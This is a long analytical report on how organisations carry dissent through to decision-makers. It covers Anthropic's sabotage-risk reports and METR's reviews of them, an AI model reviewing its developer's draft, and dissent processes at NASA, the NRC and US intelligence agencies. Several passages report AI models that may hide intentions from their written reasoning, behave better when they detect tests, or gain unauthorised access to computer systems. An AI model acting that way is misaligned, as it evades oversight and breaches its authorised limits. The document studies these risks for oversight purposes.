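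## Disagreement in AI developers' published risk assessments

Anthropic has disclosed some of its internal disagreements by publishing critical reviews alongside its assessments of how dangerous its models are. The company commissioned the reviews before anyone knew whether anything would go wrong, so they are less affected by selection than leaks and lawsuits, which reveal the disagreements that somebody wanted to expose. The reviews also contain objections in the reviewers' own words, which are rare in the launch cases.

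### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that one of Anthropic's models would act against its developer's intentions in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR.

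The Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in its colleagues' safety work. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, its leader called it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. For the pilot report, the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author, Bowman (2025), summarised the outcome by saying that the team disagreed with some of the framings but agreed with the conclusion. In an ordinary review chain, the next level might receive only that summary, written by the person whose work the team had criticised. In this case Anthropic also published the critique, with some redactions, so readers can check the summary against it.

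METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised three objections that it called significant. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. It also thought the model might recognise tests and behave better in them. The third objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged some forms of sabotage too complicated for the model. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

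For each of the report's 16 main claims, METR graded the evidence and reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, but it found at least one significant weakness in the support for five of the 16. An executive who read only a fair one-line summary, such as "METR agrees with the report", would not learn about these weaknesses.

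Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought that more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They published anyway because the subject was timely and they did not want to wait for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". Publication did not require agreement, so time pressure left the Anthropic reviewers' disagreements in print. It had the opposite effect on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol had to give NASA a single recommendation and so set aside its engineers' objection.

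But very little depended on the pilot. Opus 4 had been available since May, so the reviewers couldn't delay its launch. Anthropic (2025) had already determined that the model was below the threshold at which company policy would require such a report. Nobody had much reason to pressure the reviewers, so their candour is weak evidence of what they would write a day before a major release. The work also took about six months, and Bowman hoped later reports would be much faster.

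### How METR's objections changed between drafts

An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 23 issues, 17 minor and 6 significant. The final version lists 12, 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues had been removed, many of them because Anthropic had revised its report.

The two evaluators' objection in the invented company could be lost in this same kind of redrafting, but here METR itself decided when Anthropic had answered a point. Under Anthropic's usual procedure for staff comments, the drafters make that decision. METR also published the earlier totals, so readers can see roughly how much the report had changed under criticism.

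In response to a checklist of assumptions from METR, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody appears to have objected to the original answer, so this looks more like a case of facts never coming up, as in hidden-profile experiments, than of suppressed dissent. Asking whether anyone disagreed with the report would probably not have uncovered the problem.

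METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, to find out whether staff privately believed something different. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR approach other employees in private. By the time of publication, METR had conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency but was a weak check. If one employee in five knew of a serious discrepancy, a single interview with a random employee would miss it 80% of the time, and ten interviews would all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

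The two reviews are not fully independent endorsements, because METR received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review soon after starting work. METR did go on to gather its own evidence.

### METR's criticisms in early 2026

Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it a month later and found the evidence generally clear but objected to the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was again about tests, because Anthropic's assessment of Claude's behaviour might miss things if Claude could tell that it was being tested.

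METR had classed much the same objection as significant in October, and Anthropic clearly knew about it. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic had given the reviewers five passages that it had cut from the public version, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's new review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The disagreement was still unresolved, which suggests that some disagreements last because nobody yet has a test that would settle them.

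Anthropic's February risk report, a separate document covering all its models, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* went further than METR's earlier criticism and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

A summary could easily overstate or understate that finding. "METR disputes that the risk is very low" overstates it, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate. "METR would like more evidence" understates it, because it sounds like a request for minor improvements. An executive deciding whether to rely on the assessment needs to know that an informed outsider didn't think the argument was good enough.

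METR (2026) later published an updated version of this review, kept the original available, and added an appendix on the differences. People in an ordinary review chain rarely do this, although it would show an executive which objections had faded and when. Both of METR's reviews appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so they could influence how Anthropic handled the next model but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

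### Surveying staff

Anthropic acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a model does well on all the available tests, a developer has little choice but to ask its own researchers how capable they think the model is. They will not all agree, and the assessment's result can depend on how the company treats those in the minority.

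Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether its new model could do a junior colleague's job. Sixteen say no and four say yes. A "yes" would mean expensive new safeguards, so the survey team checks that those four understood the question. One had misread it and changes his answer, which leaves three. But suppose four of the 16 who said no had also misread the question, and two of them would have switched to "yes". Checking everyone would have raised the total to five.

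| Follow-up | Researchers who say yes |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 |
| Only those who said yes | 3 of 20 |
| Everyone | 5 of 20 |

Asking only the four outliers who answered "yes" to reconsider can lower the number of "yes" answers but can't raise it, even if every conversation is honest. The four also learn from the follow-up which answer surprised the company, and a researcher who is unsure may switch to "no" as a result.

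There is a reasonable case for rechecking only the outliers, because surprising answers are more likely to be mistakes. Suppose 5 researchers in 100 really think the model could do the job, and 10% of all researchers answer wrongly by accident. About 14 will say yes, and roughly two thirds of those will be mistaken, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those who say no. Asking only those 14 again would give nearly the right total. But this reasoning depends on assuming that very few researchers believe the model could do the job, and the survey was supposed to find out how many do. A company could avoid the problem by asking a random sample of both groups again and reporting the first answers along with the revised ones.

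Some expert samples are too small to contain a disagreement. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that an estimate of how much AI had sped up robotics research came from one interviewee.

### The disputed rating of August 2026

The August report raised Anthropic's rating for the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the incidents the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, ten days before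 the August report came out.

Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it was raising the rating because it had become less certain. It also took the unusual step of giving an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asking it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. Claude's review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the report.

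Claude began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It found the draft candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic's argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but this mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and Claude thought Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.

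Claude also wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. The Next Web's account doesn't include a reply to the remark about the dispute.

In the main-text passages that The Next Web and thezvi quote, Anthropic attributes the new rating to uncertainty and caution and doesn't mention an argument among senior staff. The dispute might still account for the odd explanation, because people on both sides can accept a text in which the company says its arguments support one rating and then chooses another. This is only a guess, since a single cautious author could have written the same thing. thezvi, who doesn't discuss the dispute, found the explanation hard to follow because Anthropic had rated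 one component of the risk "low" and so could hardly rate the whole "very low".

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic acknowledged that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of automated research having enormous effects. The 2025 pilot contained a similar statement about the probability of sabotage. These statements are better than an average that hides the spread, but they don't show whether staff estimates ranged from, say, 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%.

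### What the public, the board and the chief executive knew

The chief executive very probably knew about the dispute. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and at least one of them would almost certainly have noticed senior people fighting over its most prominent rating. If he did know, the August decision was informed, and it would have been just as informed if Claude had never mentioned the dispute.

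The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a report only after that approval. Even if staff left the dispute out of their feedback, directors could then read about it in Claude's review. It is unclear whether they knew about it before the approval.

The public learned that senior people had taken both sides of a dispute, but still doesn't know who they were, how strongly they felt, or which evidence divided them. An executive who knew only this could answer just the first of the four questions used to identify concealment.

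A published report is a poor guide to what the chief executive heard. A company can leave every internal argument out of its public documents, for reasons such as trade secrecy or embarrassment, even if its leaders listened to them all. It could also publish a frank account of a dispute even if its chief executive had only skimmed it.

Anthropic adopted the higher rating, so the people who lost the August argument presumably included those who thought the company was being too cautious. Overruling them was much less dangerous than overruling Thiokol's engineers. Someone may have wanted a rating higher than "low", which thezvi was inclined to favor, but Claude's remark isn't enough to tell.

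### AI as a reader of internal messages

Claude's review is the first published case in this field of an AI model searching a company's records and reporting a disagreement among its leaders. The method is attractive because people usually put an objection most bluntly when they first write it down, before anyone has summarised it. In the invented company, a model with access to staff messages could find the page that the second objector sent to the lead author and compare it with "continue testing long conversations" in the advisory group's summary. It could make the same kind of comparison for every release at little cost.

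An AI reviewer can also compare distant parts of a very long document. thezvi, who read the 186-page August report, complained that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections but left its conclusions unchanged. By thezvi's account, one of Claude's concerns drew on a later section in which Anthropic admitted it had repeatedly trained models on data it had meant to exclude. Anthropic had not tempered the reassurances in the earlier section to reflect this.

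Claude has a serious conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and warns against teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Few reviewers could be more dependent on Anthropic than Claude. To its credit, Claude criticised the draft for being too reassuring about Claude. But mild criticism also makes a report look more credible, and a deceptive model could not be trusted to judge whether Anthropic had missed any deception. The policy calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems are doing much of the analysis and might be able to manipulate it.

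A model can read many messages in twenty-four minutes, but it has to choose which ones. The company also chooses which channels to open to the model, and might accidentally leave out the one where the argument took place. Any search of messages would miss conversations in a corridor and the doubts that the two hesitant evaluators kept to themselves.

Staff may also write differently if they know a model will read their messages. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs, partly to spot "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. This may be a sensible security measure, but an employee who thinks the same sort of system is used to find both buried objections and suspicious colleagues might raise an objection by telephone rather than in writing.

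Suppose 30% of draft reports omit an important dispute, and an AI reviewer finds 60% of these omissions with no false alarms. If it finds nothing in a draft, the chance that the draft omits a dispute falls from 30% to about 15%. If staff move half of these disputes off the record, the reviewer finds only 30% of the omissions, and a clean result only lowers the chance to 23%. Finding a dispute is much more valuable than a clean result, because someone can ask the people involved whether it happened.

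Nobody has published real figures for how often such a reviewer succeeds. A company could estimate the success rate by running the model on the files from past decisions where it already knows who objected, and counting how many of those objections the model finds.

Searching for dissent cannot reveal a problem that nobody has noticed. The August report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Anthropic had not considered this route to misuse when it rated the risk in February, and in August it changed that earlier rating from "very low" to "low". Everyone who agreed on the February rating may have sincerely believed it was correct.

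### Whether other developers do the same

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable risk assessment from another leading developer. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The closest case METR describes is its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which used a similar checklist of assumptions. That evaluation gave an outside organisation a chance to question OpenAI, which is different from a company publishing a critique by its own staff.

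Even Anthropic's practice has gaps. Its Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out.

A developer that publishes its disagreements and mistakes will look worse than one that keeps quiet about the same things, much as experts who disagree openly look worse in the united-front model. thezvi, however, came away from the August report with a "moderately positive" view, assuming that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. But few people read a 186-page report before forming an opinion, and The Next Web's headline was about the disabled filters. If customers and investors mostly see the headlines, Anthropic's rivals have little commercial reason to publish reviews like these.

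## Ways to attach dissent to the decision paper, and how well they work

The second objector's page had shrunk to four words by the time it reached the advisory group, because everyone who handled it could rewrite it. One remedy is a dissent record, a written objection in the objector's own words that is attached to the decision paper. American government bodies have tried several versions since the 1980s, and inquiries and staff surveys give some idea of how well they have worked. Psychologists have tested other methods, which aim to draw out objections before a group settles on its view.

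### The Joint Chiefs of Staff

The heads of the American armed services advise the president as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under a chairman. Congress created the chairman's post in 1949. According to the Atlantic Council's *Roles of the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023), the chairman was meant to bring the president the chiefs' consensus, so that the president wouldn't have to sort through their differing views.

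In practice, any one service could block that consensus. Locher (2001), in *Has Goldwater-Nichols Worked*, gives an example from the Second World War, when the British wanted to divert steel from battleships to convoy escorts and landing craft. Admiral Leahy remarked that the vote looked like three to one. Admiral King replied that the Joint Chiefs were not "a voting organization" on anything that involved the Navy's interests. Locher writes that the chiefs mostly followed King's principle until 1986 and often had to water down their advice to reach agreement.

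The staff work encouraged this. Officers from each service took a paper through successive drafts, called the flimsy, the buff, the green and the red stripe, and each service could ask for changes along the way. An officer who disliked a sentence could hold out for a vaguer one. The result, which went to the president, was much like the sentence that all ten evaluators could accept.

The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser and let him give advice without the other chiefs' agreement. It also protected the other chiefs' ability to dissent. Under the current law, which GovInfo publishes, a chief who disagrees with the chairman's advice may submit a different opinion, which the chairman must present "at the same time" as his own. That timing is better than Anthropic's usual arrangement, in which the board receives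 staff feedback after the executives have decided.

The chairman's duty begins only when another chief submits a disagreement, so the rule does not reveal disagreements that chiefs keep to themselves. A four-star officer backed by a service is also much better placed to use the rule than an evaluator two levels below an advisory group. I know of no public count of how often chiefs have submitted disagreements.

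The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?* reports that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary at the time, called the advice he received uniformly good. But a reader of diluted advice can't easily tell what is missing, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. Locher's criticism of the old advice needs some discounting too, because he worked on the reform as a Senate staff member.

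### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

A recorded dissent can still have little effect. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and wanted a batch of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The Energy Department agreed about the programme but thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disagreed with the majority on both points.

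Their objections fared differently in each document:

| Document | Main reader | What it contained of the dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Key judgements of the estimate, October 2002 | Officials with clearance | The Energy Department's view in brackets, and INR's in a box at the end |
| President's Summary, October 2002 | The president | Both agencies' view of the tubes |
| Public version, October 2002 | Congress and the public | No mention of either agency's dissent |
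| Assessment of Iraq's weapons declaration, December 2002 | The president | Nothing |

The key judgements, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), open by predicting that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A note in brackets refers readers to INR's alternative view at the end. An official who read only the first paragraph would have learned that INR disagreed, but not why.

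The one-page President's Summary included the objection. National Journal (2006) reported that George W. Bush received it in early October, and that it named both agencies and gave their belief that the tubes were for conventional weapons. Mother Jones recounts that Bush nevertheless cited the tubes in his State of the Union address three months later as part of an Iraqi effort to build a nuclear weapon. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, later said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a copy of a 2004 New York Times article.

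The documents alone don't establish whether Bush read the page. If he did, this was close to an informed override, although the passages quoted in the press give the agencies' conclusion but not their evidence. If he didn't, then under the definition used here the disagreement was concealed from him, even though the page was on his desk.

A dissent attached to one paper can also be left out of the next, as happened with the December assessment. In it, the CIA criticised Iraq's weapons declaration to the United Nations for failing to explain the tubes. *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, part of a Senate committee's inquiry, notes that the assessment's title included the words "U.S. analysis" but that the known dissents were missing. The assessment went to the president anyway. INR and the Energy Department had attached their objections to the October estimate,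 but nobody had to copy them into the next paper that relied on the same claim. To prevent this, an organisation would have to attach a dissent to the disputed claim and include it in every paper that used the claim until someone resolved the disagreement.

Public readers learned the least about the dissent. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version replaced disagreements between agencies with phrases such as "most analysts assess", and left out a box showing how confident the agencies were in each judgement. Entire agencies had objected, but readers could not tell this from "most analysts", which could also mean that one junior analyst had doubts. An appendix by the Parliament of Australia marks the words in the classified excerpts that were missing from the public paper.

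The two agencies were right about the tubes. But no agency formally objected to the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles of those either. Even a perfect system for recording dissent would not have corrected that error.

### Two processes at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two formal processes for staff who disagree. Lochbaum (2015) explains in *Chillin’ at the NRC* that non-concurrence is for staff who review a draft document. A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted.

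Non-concurrence is the closest thing to a dissent record in any of these cases. Under the NRC (2020) directive, an employee first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee writes the reasons on a form, which goes into the package with the draft. The manager responsible for signing the document must review the form and can then sign the document or send it back. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form must go with it as an enclosure.

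If a rule like the NRC's raised an objection's chance of surviving each of the four hand-overs in the invented company from 0.8 to 0.98, the objection would reach the chief executive 92% of the time (0.98⁴) instead of 41%. She might still not notice it. The NRC's executive director can choose whether the main document mentions the enclosed objection, so a commissioner might have to find it among the attachments.

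The NRC tries to protect staff who object. Managers must adjust schedules where they can, and they may not hold the objector responsible for a delay. But the directive also allows a document to be signed before the process has finished, so an objection can't hold up an urgent decision indefinitely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called the process valuable and found that staff generally carried it out as intended, with room for improvement. However, carrying out the process correctly doesn't prove that it improved any decisions.

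A differing professional opinion takes much longer. Under the NRC's directive (2023), a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides and explains why. The objector has a say in setting up the panel and can appeal the decision. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. Senior officials can act sooner if safety is at immediate risk or if the objection bears on a decision the commissioners are about to make.

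Few NRC staff use the agency's process for filing differing opinions. They filed 28 between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency issued 24 decisions (NRC, 2014). Two or three cases a year could mean that staff settle nearly all disagreements by talking with their supervisors, or that they are afraid to file. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels at American agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public examples of a channel changing a policy.

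Staff surveys suggest that fear is at least part of the explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that 13% of NRC workers in 2015 said fear of reprisal would stop them disclosing a suspected violation of the law, and that 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise a safety concern. However, workers may misjudge what their colleagues would do, and the Union of Concerned Scientists is a long-standing critic of the agency.

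In a 2016 survey of people who had used the differing-opinion process, every respondent felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement, Utility Dive reported. There can't have been many respondents, since there are so few cases a year, and someone who has lost an argument may blame the dispute for a missed promotion. But Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that the survey appeared in a study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes for years before she retired. The NRC listed the study among its reasons for revising both directives.

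### NASA's Formal Dissent

NASA's protections for dissent and its independent technical authorities both grew out of the Columbia inquiry, according to NASA (2013). Under the agency's handbook (NASA, 2020), the two sides in a Formal Dissent write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal, as far as the head of the agency. A manager who overrules someone must explain the decision to that person and to the managers above.

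Presenting the case together makes it harder for a manager to soften an objection, because the objector is there to correct him. A June 2020 NASA memo also requires staff to report every Formal Dissent to at least two levels of management above the original decision, and each NASA centre to keep a list of its dissents. The agency rejected a proposal to let centres settle dissents themselves, because that would have stopped dissents from reaching the top of the agency. Under the same rule, a dissent from the lead author's conclusion in the invented company would have to reach both the internal reviewers and the advisory group, though still not the chief executive.

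The same memo changed the name from "Dissenting Opinion", on the grounds that "opinion" implied a dissent could rest on something other than data. Requiring data keeps out vague complaints, but it would also have kept out the concerns of the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. Columbia's engineers might also have struggled to meet the requirement, because they lacked data and wanted pictures of the wing to get it.

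The technical authorities look after the process. Hyde and colleagues expect them to seek out people who may disagree with a decision, warn the project manager that a dissent may be coming, and try to resolve the disagreement without a formal dissent. An active search for objectors could have helped the two hesitant evaluators. But a mediator who wants to avoid a formal case can also talk people out of good objections.

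Staff can raise a Formal Dissent only after someone has made a decision, an awkward condition that became important in the summer of 2024.

### The Starliner test flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the crew could dock only after recovering four of them. NASA then spent most of the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule.

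Rumours spread of heated debates and formal dissents over Starliner. NASA officials replied that there was no consensus yet about what to do, so there was nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). On 24 August the agency decided to bring Starliner back empty. Officials called the decision unanimous, and Steve Stich, the commercial crew programme manager, denied that there had been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

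Investigators later heard a different account when they interviewed 66 people for a report that NASA released in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes one of them: "There was yelling in meetings." Another said it was probably the ugliest environment they had been in. Some thought they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof before both shuttle accidents.

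The investigators' most relevant finding is that the technical authorities were among the groups who felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored them (quoted in Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*). People believed the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking. One interviewee remembered the mood as "Why bother?" SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that overlapping roles left it unclear who had the authority to decide.

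Two decades after Columbia, the people whose job was to protect dissent felt that nobody was listening to them. Yet the doubts did reach NASA's leaders, who acted on them. The investigators wrote that "governance intervention" was needed to get more data analysed before the final decision. The independent chain of authority plausibly helped to bring about that intervention, and if so, it did part of its job under bad conditions.

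The empty capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would have survived the trip. But one of its thrusters failed on the way down, and another failure on the same axis would have killed a crew. Anyone who judged the objectors only by the safe landing would conclude that they had been too cautious.

NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and accepted the investigators' findings. In June 2026 the agency and Boeing were still working through those findings, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA's summary of its safety panel's 2025 report also lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

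### Written judgements before the meeting

All these procedures depend on someone deciding to object. A group can avoid this dependence by asking every member for a written judgement before the discussion starts.

In the evaluators' case, the team lead could have taken a few minutes to collect that morning's private verdicts and send them up with the agreed sentence. The chief executive would then have seen that four people had doubts before the meeting and that none were on record after it. She could have asked what changed their minds and judged whether it was a good reason, such as a new test result, or a bad one, such as the lead's wish to finish by Friday.

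Writing down a view also seems to make people less likely to give in to a group. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who wrote down their own judgement of line lengths before hearing the group's wrong answer conformed less than people who had written nothing. But someone who has committed to a view may also resist a good argument against it.

The three internal reviewers had no objections to report, so the form should also ask what each person knows that the others may not. If that question raised each reviewer's chance of mentioning a private fact from 40% to 80%, all three warnings would come up in about half of meetings (0.8³ ≈ 51%) instead of one in 16 (0.4³ ≈ 6%).

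### Devil's advocates

Another common suggestion is to appoint someone to argue against the group's preferred option. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory studies and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, is less impressed by devil's advocates. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really disagreed with three kinds of devil's advocate. In the first version, the group didn't know what the advocate privately believed. In the second, it knew the advocate agreed with the assigned position, and in the third, it knew the advocate disagreed with it. The real dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three. An earlier study had suggested that devil's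 advocates mostly prompt people to think up more support for what they already believe.

These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no criticism, whereas Nemeth and her colleagues compared one with a real opponent. A sensible company would listen to real objectors and use a devil's advocate when there are none. Nemeth also argues, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), that dissent makes the majority think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, the two evaluators' objection would be worth hearing even if the patch turned out to be fine.

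A devil's advocate can further conceal real disagreement. Suppose the advisory group's recommendation includes the line "A devil's advocate raised the risk of new wordings, and the group was satisfied." The chief executive would reasonably assume the objection was an exercise and wouldn't guess that two people believe it.

### What recording dissent costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. The NRC can take 27 weeks to decide on a differing professional opinion, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the agency handle differing opinions faster, match the effort to the safety significance, and resolve more of them without escalation. That is reasonable for small matters, but making disputes easier to settle at lower levels also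 makes it easier for an objection to stop before it reaches senior decision-makers.

If objecting had no downside for evaluators, they might do it too often. Suppose ten evaluators each independently object to one safe release in five. Then 89% of safe releases would reach the chief executive with at least one objection (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and she would soon stop reading the objections. If each evaluator objected to only one in fifty, the figure would be 18%, and an objection would get her attention. At the other extreme, the NRC has only two or three cases a year.

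People can also use dissent as a tactic. Hyde and colleagues describe NASA projects where people delayed decisions just by threatening to file a Formal Dissent. They think, though, that disagreements more often drag on because nobody files one. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim head a letter of "formal dissent" from the White House's changes to the agency (Flying, 2025). The employees may have been right about the changes, but a process for settling engineering disputes is poorly suited to disputes over national policy.

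Recording dissent can also push the real argument out of the recorded meeting. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. This fits the united-front model. A dissent record that only the chief executive reads should do less harm, but staff at an AI company know that a lawsuit could make it public.

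Leaving out objectors' names protects them only partly. The best reason to take the two evaluators seriously is that they broke the safeguard, and everyone on the team knows who did that, so giving this reason would identify them.

### A release decided in days

An AI developer that has a week to decide on a release can't wait for an NRC panel. It could still borrow the cheaper parts of these procedures:

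| Device | Time needed | Use before a fast release |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgements before discussion | Minutes per person | Yes, every time |
| Objector's own page enclosed with the paper | An hour or two | Yes, if anyone still objects |
| Devil's advocate | Half a day | Only if nobody objects |
| Formal Dissent on NASA's model | Days, if expedited | Only with a pause between decision and release |
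| Review by an expert panel | Months | No, but useful afterwards |

All the times except the panel's are rough guesses. Written judgements seem to give the most benefit for the time they take, because objectors need only enough courage to answer a question that everyone else is answering too. The enclosed page then gives the chief executive their reasons. Because an attachment is easy to miss, the first page of the recommendation should mention it in a sentence that the objectors have approved.

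NASA's process needs one change for AI companies, which is a pause between the decision and the release. If a company decides on Thursday morning and releases the model that afternoon, a right to dissent from the decision is nearly useless. Even a 24-hour pause would let an evaluator who learns of the decision tell the chief executive that the decision paper left something out. The expert panel could review the patch after release, which would at least settle the question before the next model.

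The Iraq summary suggests that the chief executive should also answer the objection in writing before the release. NASA already expects managers to explain their decision when they overrule a dissent. The chief executive could hardly explain why she expects the patch to stop new wordings without knowing that two evaluators doubt it, whereas a signature would show only that the paper reached her desk. Her staff could draft the answer for her, so the objectors should see it before the model goes out.

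## Reporting routes that bypass the review chain

Suppose the invented company has no rule about enclosing dissent, and a week before the release the second objector learns that the one-page recommendation doesn't mention him. He can write directly to the chief executive, which may be enough in a small company. In a large one, her assistant may forward the message to the advisory group for comment, which returns it to the people who left him out of the recommendation.

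AI developers and some governments have set up formal routes for staff who get no answer from the people above them. Nearly all of these routes are for reporting broken rules or grave danger. The evaluator thinks his colleagues have misjudged a patch, but he isn't alleging a broken rule or grave danger.

### Company channels

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must let them choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Without that executive, an employee might have to complain to the officer about the officer's own decision. If the report is about the officer's conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member.

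The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. This is an improvement on the review chain, where a rejected objection can disappear. But the policy doesn't specify how much detail the directors get, and an update that said only "two reports, neither substantiated" would arguably comply.

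A quarterly update is also slow. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. If an employee files a report at a random point in the quarter, the chance that the next update comes within 27 days is about 30% (27/91). If the employee files a week before release, the chance that the update comes in time is about 8% (7/91). The board hears sooner only if the company finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

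In March 2026 Anthropic announced more reporting channels and a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An evaluator might well ask whether the policy allows the lead author to drop his comment, even if he would never accuse her of misconduct. The announcement doesn't say whether the board hears about inquiries as well as reports.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that the first published version of this reporting policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

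OpenAI published a general policy on raising concerns in 2024. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework refers staff to that policy if they suspect a breach of the framework or have concerns about how the company applies it. This is a little broader than Anthropic's wording, but the framework sets no schedule for telling the board. Microsoft's 2025 framework is broader still, since staff can use the company's ordinary channels to raise concerns about AI governance in general. xAI's 2025 framework has a much higher threshold, mentioning protection for employees who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

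### California's SB 53

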